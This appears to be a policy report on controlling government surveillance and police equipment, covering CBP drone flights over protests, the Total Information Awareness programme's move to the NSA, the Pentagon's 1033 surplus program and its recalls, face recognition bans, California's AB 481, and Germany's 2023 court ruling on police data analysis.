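CBP has used the Predators over protests too. In May 2020 one circled Minneapolis at about 20,000 feet after a police officer killed George Floyd. In June 2025 two flew over Los Angeles during protests against immigration raids. They had no call signs during the first weekend, but amateur trackers identified them from flight data and air traffic radio. CBP confirmed the flights on 11 June. palabra's *Predator drones shift from border patrol to protest surveillance* reports that the flights continued for at least four days after that weekend.

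In a statement quoted in TWZ's *Department Of Homeland Security Predator B Drones Are Orbiting Over Los Angeles*, CBP said the drones were supporting ICE and other federal officers and watching for threats to their safety. It said it was "not engaged in the surveillance of First Amendment activities", a category that includes peaceful protest. It also said it had no face recognition software and that the cameras couldn't show a face or a number plate, although they could show clothing colour, a backpack and sometimes a gun carried openly.

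A camera used to watch for threats to officers at a protest also films the protesters. The *Letter to DHS on Aerial Surveillance* from Senator Markey's office accepts that extraordinary circumstances could justify surveillance flights over protests, but warns that DHS could later run face recognition on the images. If CBP described its cameras correctly, face recognition wouldn't work on the drone video alone. But analysts could use the video to follow a protester to a street camera, as analysts in Baltimore did with suspects.

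The 2018 memo would have restricted the governor of California's use of a National Guard drone to monitor the same crowd, but it doesn't bind CBP.

Approving individual flights may soon be impractical. Rahman (2026), in *AI drone "first responders" could soon track migrants at US border*, reports that Border Patrol, part of CBP, is researching drones that launch themselves from docking stations. CBP hadn't decided to buy any as of November. The drones would take off within five minutes of an alert, ideally three, then use AI to detect and follow people and vehicles. No senior official could properly consider a request in that time, so CBP would need to set conditions before buying, including which alerts can launch a drone, whom it may follow, and whether CBP may lend it to another agency.

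### Total Information Awareness

In 2003 Congress tried to write a funding ban that would still apply if a technology moved to another agency. The Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, had set up an office in 2002 to develop Total Information Awareness (TIA), software that would search government databases and personal records for signs of a coming terrorist attack. The office's head, retired admiral John Poindexter, was best known for his part in the Iran-Contra affair, a 1980s scandal over secret arms sales, and his past added to the alarm about privacy. He resigned in August 2003.

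That September, Congress passed a defence spending act that ended the programme's funding. The ban, printed in the Congressional Record's *Conference Report on H.R. 2658, Department of Defense Appropriations Act, 2004* (2003), was broader than the later condition on the satellite office. It applied to money in "this or any other Act" and covered successor programmes, every federal department, and individual components that DARPA had developed. Lawmakers also ordered DARPA to close Poindexter's office immediately and let only a few of its projects continue at the agency, including two on war games and one on automatic translation.

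But the same section exempted a counterterrorism intelligence programme of "processing, analysis, and collaboration tools", which was described only in a classified annex. Agencies could use these tools in military operations abroad, or in foreign intelligence work conducted wholly overseas or wholly against non-US citizens.

National Journal's *TIA Lives On* (2006) found that two major parts of TIA had moved to a research unit at National Security Agency (NSA) headquarters. The prototype that connected TIA's other tools was renamed "Basketball", and Genoa II, software to help analysts anticipate attacks, was renamed "Topsail". An executive at the main contractor told subcontractors that "a new sponsor has come forward", and another employee reminded staff to describe TIA as terminated. Basketball had funding until at least September 2004. Topsail received a $3.7 million contract in October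 2005, but by the following February the government was cancelling it for lack of money.

National Journal's conclusion that TIA had been "stopped in name only" is slightly overstated, because the ban did close the DARPA office and the exemption may have made the move legal. The documents didn't show that the NSA had used the tools in its then-controversial eavesdropping on people in the United States. Poindexter's former deputy said the agency hadn't done so as part of his office's research, but he couldn't say what it had done separately.

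The move made the work much harder for outsiders to scrutinise. Before the move, Poindexter gave speeches about TIA, and DARPA held conferences to explain it to contractors. In February 2006 Wyden asked intelligence officials at a public hearing whether the projects had moved elsewhere. Democracy Now!'s transcript, *Total Information Awareness Lives On Inside the National Security Agency*, records two of them saying they didn't know. A third, General Michael Hayden, who had recently led the NSA, offered to answer in closed session.

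The prototype had included privacy protections, and National Journal reported that its new sponsor may have dropped them or scaled them back. If so, the harm to privacy went beyond secrecy, because a ban meant to protect privacy helped weaken or remove the safeguards while work on the search tools continued.

### Controlling an owner or a capability

The wording of each control determined what it could reach.

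| Control | What it covered | What stayed outside |
|---|---|---|
| Satellite funding condition | Starting one named office with money from the act | The older route for civil requests |
| Pentagon drone rule | Drones the Pentagon paid for or its personnel fly | CBP's Predators |
| TIA funding ban | The programme, its successors and its components, in any department | Intelligence tools in the classified annex |

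The Pentagon's drone rule restricts the owner of the aircraft. It is fairly easy to enforce because the Secretary's subordinates hold the aircraft, and one refusal keeps the aircraft on the ground. But this kind of rule works well only while nobody else can supply the same equipment or data. In 2007, police couldn't buy a spy satellite and commercial images were less detailed, so the intelligence agencies could effectively decide what police saw. CBP, however, could buy its own Reapers. A list of surplus items that the Pentagon may not give to police has the same weakness if police can buy those items from a dealer.

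A rule can instead control a *capability*, meaning what a system can do, regardless of who owns it. Washington State's warrant requirement for cell-site simulators applies no matter how police got the device. The SAFER SKIES conditions apply to any state or local agency that disables drones under the act, whether its equipment came from the Army or a commercial seller.

Rules of this kind are harder to write because a term like "data mining" covers a bank's fraud checks as well as TIA, so a general ban would stop a lot of harmless work. Congress avoided that problem in 2003 by naming only TIA, its successors and its components. Enforcing the ban then required someone to recognise those components under new names, and few people outside the intelligence agencies had the clearance to inspect them.

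A rule on the capability could bar any agency from filming a protest from the air unless a named senior official had found a specific threat to life. It would have applied in Minneapolis and Los Angeles regardless of who owned the drones. The Homeland Security Secretary could impose it on CBP with a memo like the Pentagon's, but a later Secretary could withdraw it just as easily. An act of Congress could bind every federal agency and would be harder to undo.

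## Taking equipment back: recalls, audits and moratoria

New approval rules don't affect equipment that police already have. To take it back, an official needs to know where it is and have a legal right to demand it. The best evidence on whether recalls work, and on what happens to crime afterwards, comes from the 1033 program for surplus military equipment.

### What the Pentagon gives away and what it lends

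Congress authorised such transfers in the defence act for fiscal year 1990 and made the authority permanent in section 1033 of the act for 1997. The version now in force, *Excess personal property* in the U.S. Code, lets the Secretary of Defense transfer items that the Pentagon no longer needs and considers suitable for law enforcement, including small arms and ammunition. The police take items as is and pay all costs after the transfer. Requests related to drugs, terrorism, border security or disasters get preference.

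The Pentagon's Defense Logistics Agency (DLA) runs the program. DLA's *LESO Public Information* lists more than $8.4 billion in equipment transferred since the program began, including $164 million in fiscal year 2025. DLA's *LESO/1033 Program FAQs* gives a total of $7.6 billion and lists about 6,500 participating agencies as of July 2026. Both totals use the price the armed forces originally paid, sometimes decades ago, so they overstate what the equipment is worth now.

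Most of the equipment that the Defense Logistics Agency (DLA) provides to police is clothing, tools and office supplies. Small arms make up less than 2% of it and tactical vehicles less than 1%. The rules depend on whether an item is *controlled*, a category that covers military items such as rifles, night-vision goggles and mine-resistant trucks. DLA has traditionally lent controlled items, while police keep other items, such as filing cabinets.

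A local department sends its request to a coordinator appointed by the state's governor. If the coordinator approves, DLA staff check the justification and the quantity. The limits in 2017 were one small arm of each type per officer, one Humvee for every three officers, and one mine-resistant truck per agency. The truck limit didn't depend on the number of officers, so even a very small department could qualify for one. About 30% of the participating state and local agencies had ten officers or fewer.

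The law also requires each recipient of controlled items to train its staff, including in de-escalation, and to certify every year, with the authorisation of its local governing body, that it has published rules for using the items. These conditions are sensible, but a recipient can certify that it has published rules without showing that anyone follows them.

The Pentagon's own policy is to withhold 133 classes of supplies from police, including armed vehicles, explosives, body armour and guns of .50 calibre or more. The law bans the transfer of only four types of item: bayonets, grenades other than stun and flash-bang grenades, armed tracked combat vehicles, and armed drones. The Pentagon can change its own list, but changing the legal ban takes an act of Congress. The ban covers transfers to tribal, state and local police, but not to federal agencies.

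DLA requires each state to complete a full inventory of controlled items every year, and DLA staff visit a selection of departments in each state every two years. The state coordinator must review at least 8% of participating agencies annually. DLA can suspend an agency that breaks the rules, or expel it and make it return its controlled equipment at its own expense.

### The agency that didn't exist

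In late 2016, investigators from GAO, Congress's audit office, tested these checks by inventing a federal law enforcement agency. They built a website for it and emailed an application with a false address and staff numbers. DLA asked for some corrections and then approved the agency. When DLA staff asked which law had created the agency, the investigators made up a section of the U.S. Code, and nobody telephoned to check.

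GAO's *DOD Excess Property* (2017) reports that investigators got approval for more than 100 controlled items, worth about $1.2 million, less than a week after asking for equipment. The items included night-vision goggles, simulated rifles and simulated pipe bombs, some of which could become lethal with parts that anyone can buy. An investigator collected the items from three warehouses. Staff at two didn't ask for valid identification, and one warehouse handed over 51 infrared illuminators instead of 48.

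The test covered only the federal route, where agencies apply directly to DLA. A fake sheriff's office would also have to deceive a state coordinator, who is more likely to know which sheriff's offices exist. The Pentagon accepted all four of GAO's recommendations, and in April 2017 DLA staff visited 13 of the 25 federal agencies then in the program.

A less publicised finding, which may matter more today, is that DLA didn't inspect controlled items after federal agencies received them, because the items become the agency's property on receipt. Federal agencies received about a third of all controlled items from 2013 to 2015. When GAO surveyed the largest of these recipients, five of the 13 that answered either didn't track what their field offices had obtained or didn't know whether they tracked it.

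### The recall, and two reversals

In 2014 police in Ferguson, Missouri, confronted protesters with military-style weapons and armoured vehicles. President Obama ordered a review and, in January 2015, created the Law Enforcement Equipment Working Group by executive order. The group's list of banned equipment covered purchases with federal money as well as transfers, so a sheriff could not use a Homeland Security grant to buy a banned item, but could still use the department's own funds.

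DLA had issued police only three of the banned types of equipment, and by 1 April 2016 it had recovered 126 tracked armoured vehicles, 138 grenade launchers and 1,623 bayonets. It had stopped issuing the grenade launchers in 1999, so police had held some of them for at least 16 years. DLA could recall the equipment because it still owned it and had a record of who held it.

| Date | Measure | Change | Items recalled |
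|---|---|---|---|
| January 2015 | Executive Order 13688 | Led to bans on equipment including tracked armoured vehicles, grenade launchers and bayonets | 1,887 |
| November 2015 | Defence act for 2016 | Required local authorisation, published rules and a public website | None |
| August 2017 | Executive Order 13809 | Revoked the 2015 order | None |
| January 2021 | Defence act for 2021 | Banned the four types of item listed above and added training duties | 63 bayonets |
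| May 2022 | Executive Order 14074 | Banned silencers and restricted vehicles with no commercial use | 240 silencers |
| January 2025 | Executive Order 14148 | Revoked the 2022 order | None |
| April 2025 | Executive Order 14288 | Ordered officials to provide more surplus equipment | None |

Each of the two restrictive orders lasted less than three years. The order revoking the first (White House, 2017) said that the working group's recommendations "do not reflect the policy of the executive branch". The two acts of Congress are still in force but are narrower. For example, the 2015 ban covered all tracked armoured vehicles, while the 2021 act covers only armed ones.

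The 2017 reversal had less effect on bayonets than either side expected. Only five agencies had any when Congress banned them in 2021. DLA never resumed issuing grenade launchers because its own 1999 decision to stop still applied.

### Why a rifle recall is getting harder

The 2025 orders have had more practical effect. DLA removed silencers from its prohibited list in February 2025. Since that August, it has ranked police second only to military units for surplus, ahead of the other special programmes, such as those for firefighters and schools.

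In March 2026 DLA also began giving local police ownership of small arms, starting with two held by a sheriff's office in Michigan. Larry Goerge, the state's coordinator, said in *Removing roadblocks* (Joy, 2026) that departments could now treat the weapons like any they had bought. They no longer have to report damage or modifications. This will save small departments a lot of paperwork, and the change in ownership doesn't make the weapons more dangerous.

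But transferring ownership to police departments weakens the legal basis for a recall. Departments hold about 40,000 small arms from the program, and a future president couldn't simply demand the return of any that the Pentagon no longer owned. Inspections may end too, as they did for federal agencies. The duty to certify rules and training may survive, because the law defines controlled property by the type of item, regardless of who owns it. DLA's FAQs still describe controlled property as always belonging to the Pentagon, so they aren't a reliable guide to the current rule.

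At a seminar in May 2026, a DLA official said that accountability for controlled property remained the agency's highest priority. Yet three months earlier, the agency's program office had asked for a better way to check whether departments were getting too much equipment. DPAS's *Property Allocation Research* (2026), which contains the request, says that staff can't see past and current transfers well enough. It also lists the order to provide more equipment among the reasons for the request.

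### Two studies that found benefits

When Attorney General Jeff Sessions announced the 2017 reversal, he said studies had shown that the equipment reduced crime, assaults on officers and complaints against them. This accurately summarized two papers published that year in the same economics journal.

Economists studying such equipment have to deal with the possibility that rising crime leads police to ask for more of it. Bove and Gavrilova (2017), in *Police officer on the frontline or a soldier?*, used a source of variation that no county controls. High military spending leaves the Pentagon with more surplus later. They therefore compared counties that often received equipment with counties that rarely did, in years after high and low military spending. Their basic model was:

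*Y*(*c*, *t*) = *β* × ln(1 + *E*(*c*, *t* − 1)) + controls + error

*Y* is the number of crimes per 100,000 people in county *c* in year *t*, and *E* is the value of the equipment the county received the year before. The controls account for permanent differences between counties, events affecting a whole state in a given year, and changes in income and population. If *β* is negative, more equipment is associated with less crime.

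Their most cautious estimate was that 10% more equipment prevented 5.9 crimes per 100,000 people, or 0.24% of the average crime rate. That much extra equipment cost about $5,800 per county per year, and they valued the benefit at roughly $112,000. Arrests didn't rise, so they concluded that the sight of the equipment probably deterred criminals.

*Peacekeeping Force* (Harris, Park and colleagues, 2017) combined county data on equipment with hand-collected data on complaints. It found fewer complaints, fewer assaults on officers and more drug arrests. According to Bove and Gavrilova, it also found less property crime.

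### How a list of shipments became an inventory

Both papers used careful statistical methods, but the data couldn't support them, partly because the papers combined all the police departments in a county. Suppose a city's recorded crimes fall from 3,000 to 2,700 while a suburb with 300 crimes receives an armoured truck and sees no change. The county has more equipment and 9% less recorded crime, but crime fell only in the city, which didn't receive the truck.

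The other problem was the equipment list, which the Pentagon had released in 2014 in response to requests from journalists. The economists used its items and shipping dates to work out what police had held in each earlier year. Good Authority's *The Trump administration said that militarizing the police reduces crime* (2020) explains that the list included only what agencies had on hand in 2014. If a department got ten rifles in 2007, returned them in 2011 and received a truck in 2012, the list would show only the truck, and a researcher would conclude that the department had nothing before 2012.

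Departments return or pass on about one in five weapons and vehicles within five years. They might return equipment after crime falls, or after crime rises and they buy something better. Nobody knows which is more common, so researchers can't assume that the resulting errors in the estimates cancel out.

In *Counterevidence of crime-reduction effects from federal grants of military equipment*, Gunderson, Cohen and colleagues (2021) reproduced the results of the earlier analyses using the 2014 data. When they used newer records for each police agency, the effect on crime disappeared. Emory University's *Militarizing police does not reduce crime, new Emory data analysis finds* (2020) notes that these better records existed because the Obama rules had required quarterly inventories. The Trump administration had used findings from the weaker 2014 data to justify revoking those rules.

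The new analysis doesn't prove that the equipment had no effect in the earlier years. The government kept no inventories from before 2014, and many departments have poor records, so researchers can probably never repeat the original studies with correct data.

### What the recall tested, and what it didn't

Kenneth Lowande, a political scientist at the University of Michigan, avoided much of this problem by studying what happened when police lost equipment. The 2015 recall came suddenly, most departments complied, and some places escaped it for reasons that probably had nothing to do with crime. Mummolo's *Re-evaluating police militarization* calls it a natural experiment, meaning that events had divided departments into groups almost as a researcher might have.

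Lowande examined 3.8 million archived inventory records and compared several hundred departments that had lost equipment in the recall with similar ones that hadn't. He found essentially no difference in violent crime or officer safety, according to the University of Michigan's *Seizing military weapons does not increase violent crime nor risk police safety* (2020).

This is good evidence against the claim that the recall would endanger the public or the police, but it doesn't show that police could give up all their military equipment without any effect. Bayonets made up 86% of the items recalled, and hardly any officer would have used one. Departments kept their rifles and wheeled armoured trucks, and a department that lost a tracked vehicle could often send a wheeled one instead.

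Some outcomes are also too rare for a study of this size to detect changes in them. Criminals kill roughly 50 to 60 American officers in a typical year, across about 18,000 agencies. A few hundred departments might have only one or two such deaths a year between them, so the study could miss even a large change in the risk. Its results on assaults and violent crime are more useful to a reviewer because those are much more common.

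Lowande points out that some studies linking military equipment to police violence used the same faulty records. The finding that departments with more equipment killed more civilians, which reform groups often cite, therefore needs the same caution as the finding that equipment reduces crime.

A city can learn little from these studies about face recognition or data software. Police use these tools far more often than bayonets, and a department that loses them may have no similar replacement. A city that withdraws such a system should first record how often officers use it and what they achieve with it, so the city can measure what changes.

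### San Diego's 65,500 scans

San Diego missed an opportunity to do this. From 2012, police in the region used a system that let an officer photograph someone in the street and compare the face with the county's booking photographs. In a 2013 report on the system, the Center for Investigative Reporting called face recognition "once a battlefield tool" because US forces had used it in Iraq and Afghanistan. But a commercial supplier, FaceFirst, provided San Diego's software, so the system used a method the military had used but probably wasn't a military product.

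Local, state and federal agencies had the system on 1,309 phones and tablets, and officers used it to scan about 65,500 faces from 2016 to 2018. That averages around 50 scans per device, or one every three weeks. Either most officers had little need for it or a few used it heavily.

Nobody tracked the results, so after seven years the police couldn't show how often the system had helped or misled them. A police spokesman told Fast Company in 2019 that he didn't know of any arrest or prosecution connected with it. The system may still have been useful, since a scan that confirmed a man's name so he could go home would have been a success without an arrest. But at a false positive rate of 1 in 1,000, which is good for a large search, 65,500 scans of people who weren't in the database would have produced about 65 wrong matches.

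The programme ended because a state law, AB 1215, banned face recognition for three years from January 2020 on cameras that officers wear or carry. San Diego's regional planning agency, which ran the system, switched it off just before the law took effect. The ban was easy to obey because one agency controlled the software for everyone. The ban didn't cover fixed cameras or detectives searching with a picture from a shop's security video.

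A moratorium gives legislators time to find out whether a system works, but California's AB 1215 didn't require a study, so when it expired at the start of 2023, they knew little more about the value of street scans than they had in 2019. Bills in 2022, 2023 and 2024 to restore the ban or regulate police face recognition all failed. Since the ban expired, California police departments have been free under state law to use face recognition on body cameras unless local rules forbid it.

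No report seems to show San Diego reviving its old system, but officers may no longer need one. The app that US Customs and Border Protection released for local police in November 2025 did a similar job without regional software, although California restricts how far local police may help with immigration enforcement. A ban with a fixed end date should therefore specify what evidence would justify ending it and who must collect that evidence.

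### California's vote on military equipment

California's AB 481, passed in 2021, is a more durable control. It covers equipment such as drones, ground robots, armoured vehicles, tear gas and sound cannons, whether police get it from the Pentagon, from a dealer or through a grant. A police or sheriff's department must publish a policy on each type, and its elected governing body must approve the policy in a public vote before the department acquires or uses the equipment.

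The law also covered equipment that departments already had, so it is a control after transfer as well as before. Departments had to start seeking approval for this equipment by 1 May 2022. If the governing body hadn't approved a policy within 180 days of receiving it, the department had to stop using the equipment until it did. This default favours the public, because a council that does nothing stops the use.

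Before approving a policy, the governing body must find that the equipment is necessary because no reasonable alternative would achieve the same safety for officers and civilians. Each year the department must report how it used the equipment, the cost, any complaints and any violations of the policy, and hold a public meeting on the report. The governing body then decides whether to renew its approval.

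The dispute over San Francisco's police robots shows that the AB 481 process can work. The law made the department publish its proposal to let robots use lethal force, so the public could object before the city's police had used one to kill anyone.

Evidence on compliance across the state is thin. AB 481 doesn't assign a state agency to collect or check the reports, so residents or journalists have to compare each one with what they know about the department. The law also sets no fine for a department that ignores it.

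Departments can also use the law's definitions to avoid it. The law exempts standard-issue service weapons, and some departments, including San Francisco's, have treated semi-automatic rifles as standard issue, which lets them leave the rifles out of the policy. The same rifle would need approval in a department that issued it only to a special team. Classifying weapons by what they can do, instead of by how many officers carry them, would close this gap.

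### Local surveillance ordinances

AB 481 covers drones but not most software. Some cities and counties fill that gap with surveillance ordinances, which usually require police to publish a policy and get elected officials' approval before they buy or use surveillance technology. Santa Clara County in California passed an early one in 2016. About two dozen places now have similar ordinances, and several also ban face recognition.

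San Diego passed its ordinance in 2022, after residents learned that the city's new streetlights contained cameras police could use. The ordinance gave the city a year to review the technologies it already had. Staff found hundreds, too many to review in that time, and the council extended the deadline by three years. A city could review the most important systems sooner by starting with those that identify or follow people.

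Some police have got around bans on face recognition by having another agency run the search. The Washington Post reported in 2024 that San Francisco police had asked outside agencies for face searches at least five times since the city's 2019 ban, apparently without getting a match. Police in Austin, Texas, had received the results of at least 13 searches from a neighbouring department. These numbers are small compared with San Diego's 65,500 scans, so the bans probably prevented a great deal of use. But an ordinance should also forbid police to ask for or accept another agency's results.

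New Orleans had a more serious failure. A 2022 ordinance let police use face recognition only to find suspects in certain serious crimes, and required reports to the city council. In May 2025 the Post revealed that officers had been receiving live alerts for about two years from a private network of more than 200 cameras, which scanned passers-by for people on a watchlist. The police superintendent had paused the alerts the month before. The cameras belonged to a non-profit, so even a full review of police purchases would not have revealed them.

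New York City's version requires the police to disclose their surveillance technology and how they use it, but not to seek approval. In 2022 the city's inspector general for the police found that the published policies mostly met the wording of the law, but relied on general statements and grouped different technologies together. A reader could learn from the policies that the police had drones, but not what any particular drone could do. The police rejected most of the inspector general's recommendations.

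Voters can also loosen such rules. In March 2024 San Franciscans approved Proposition E, which lets police use a new surveillance technology for a year before the board has approved a policy for it. The measure loosened the city's own ordinance but not AB 481, because a local vote can't override state law. Both laws cover drones, so police still need the board's approval to use them.

### What the German court required

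On 16 February 2023 Germany's Federal Constitutional Court ruled on what police may do with data they already have, whereas American courts have mostly ruled on how police collect it, as in the decision against Baltimore's aerial cameras. The Society for Civil Rights, a group that brings test cases, had coordinated the complaints against similar laws in Hesse and Hamburg. Police in Hesse had used hessenDATA, a version of Palantir's Gotham software, since 2017, but Hamburg hadn't started using such software.

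German police may generally reuse data for a new purpose only if that purpose would justify collecting the data again. The Court held that automated analysis needs further justification, because joining records can reveal things about a person that no single record contains. A witness statement, a traffic accident and a friend's arrest may each be harmless in a file, but software that connects them can make the witness look like a gang member. The analysis therefore interferes with the right to control one's personal data, separately from the original collection.

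How strict the conditions must be depends on the data and the method. The conditions must be stricter when the police include more data, more sensitive data, or data about people who have given them no reason to investigate. The method matters because searching for a named suspect's known addresses is less intrusive than using software that looks for patterns, scores people or learns rules that officers can't understand.

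Police may use far-reaching analysis only to protect especially important interests, such as life or liberty, and only when specific facts point to a danger. To let police use the software earlier or for lesser crimes, lawmakers must limit the data and methods in the law itself. The Court found that both laws allowed almost unlimited analysis to prevent listed crimes, without requiring a specific enough danger. Police could have used it to profile people who had merely come into contact with a suspect.

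The Court struck down Hamburg's law at once. It let Hesse continue under stricter conditions until the end of September 2023, because police there were already using the software thousands of times a year. This was a reasonable way to avoid cutting off investigations, but it favored the state that had adopted the software first over the one that had waited.

Hesse passed a law in July 2023 that set out more precisely which data police may analyse and when, and the state kept using hessenDATA. The ruling had restricted the analysis without banning the product, which helps explain why other states went ahead. Bavaria passed its own law in 2024, and its police began regular use of Palantir's software that year. The Society for Civil Rights challenged the Bavarian law in July 2025, arguing that it allows analysis too early and covers too many people who aren't suspected of anything.

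Police in Baden-Württemberg signed a contract with Palantir in 2025, before state law allowed them to use the software. When the state parliament passed such a law that November, the state had already committed to paying about €25 million.
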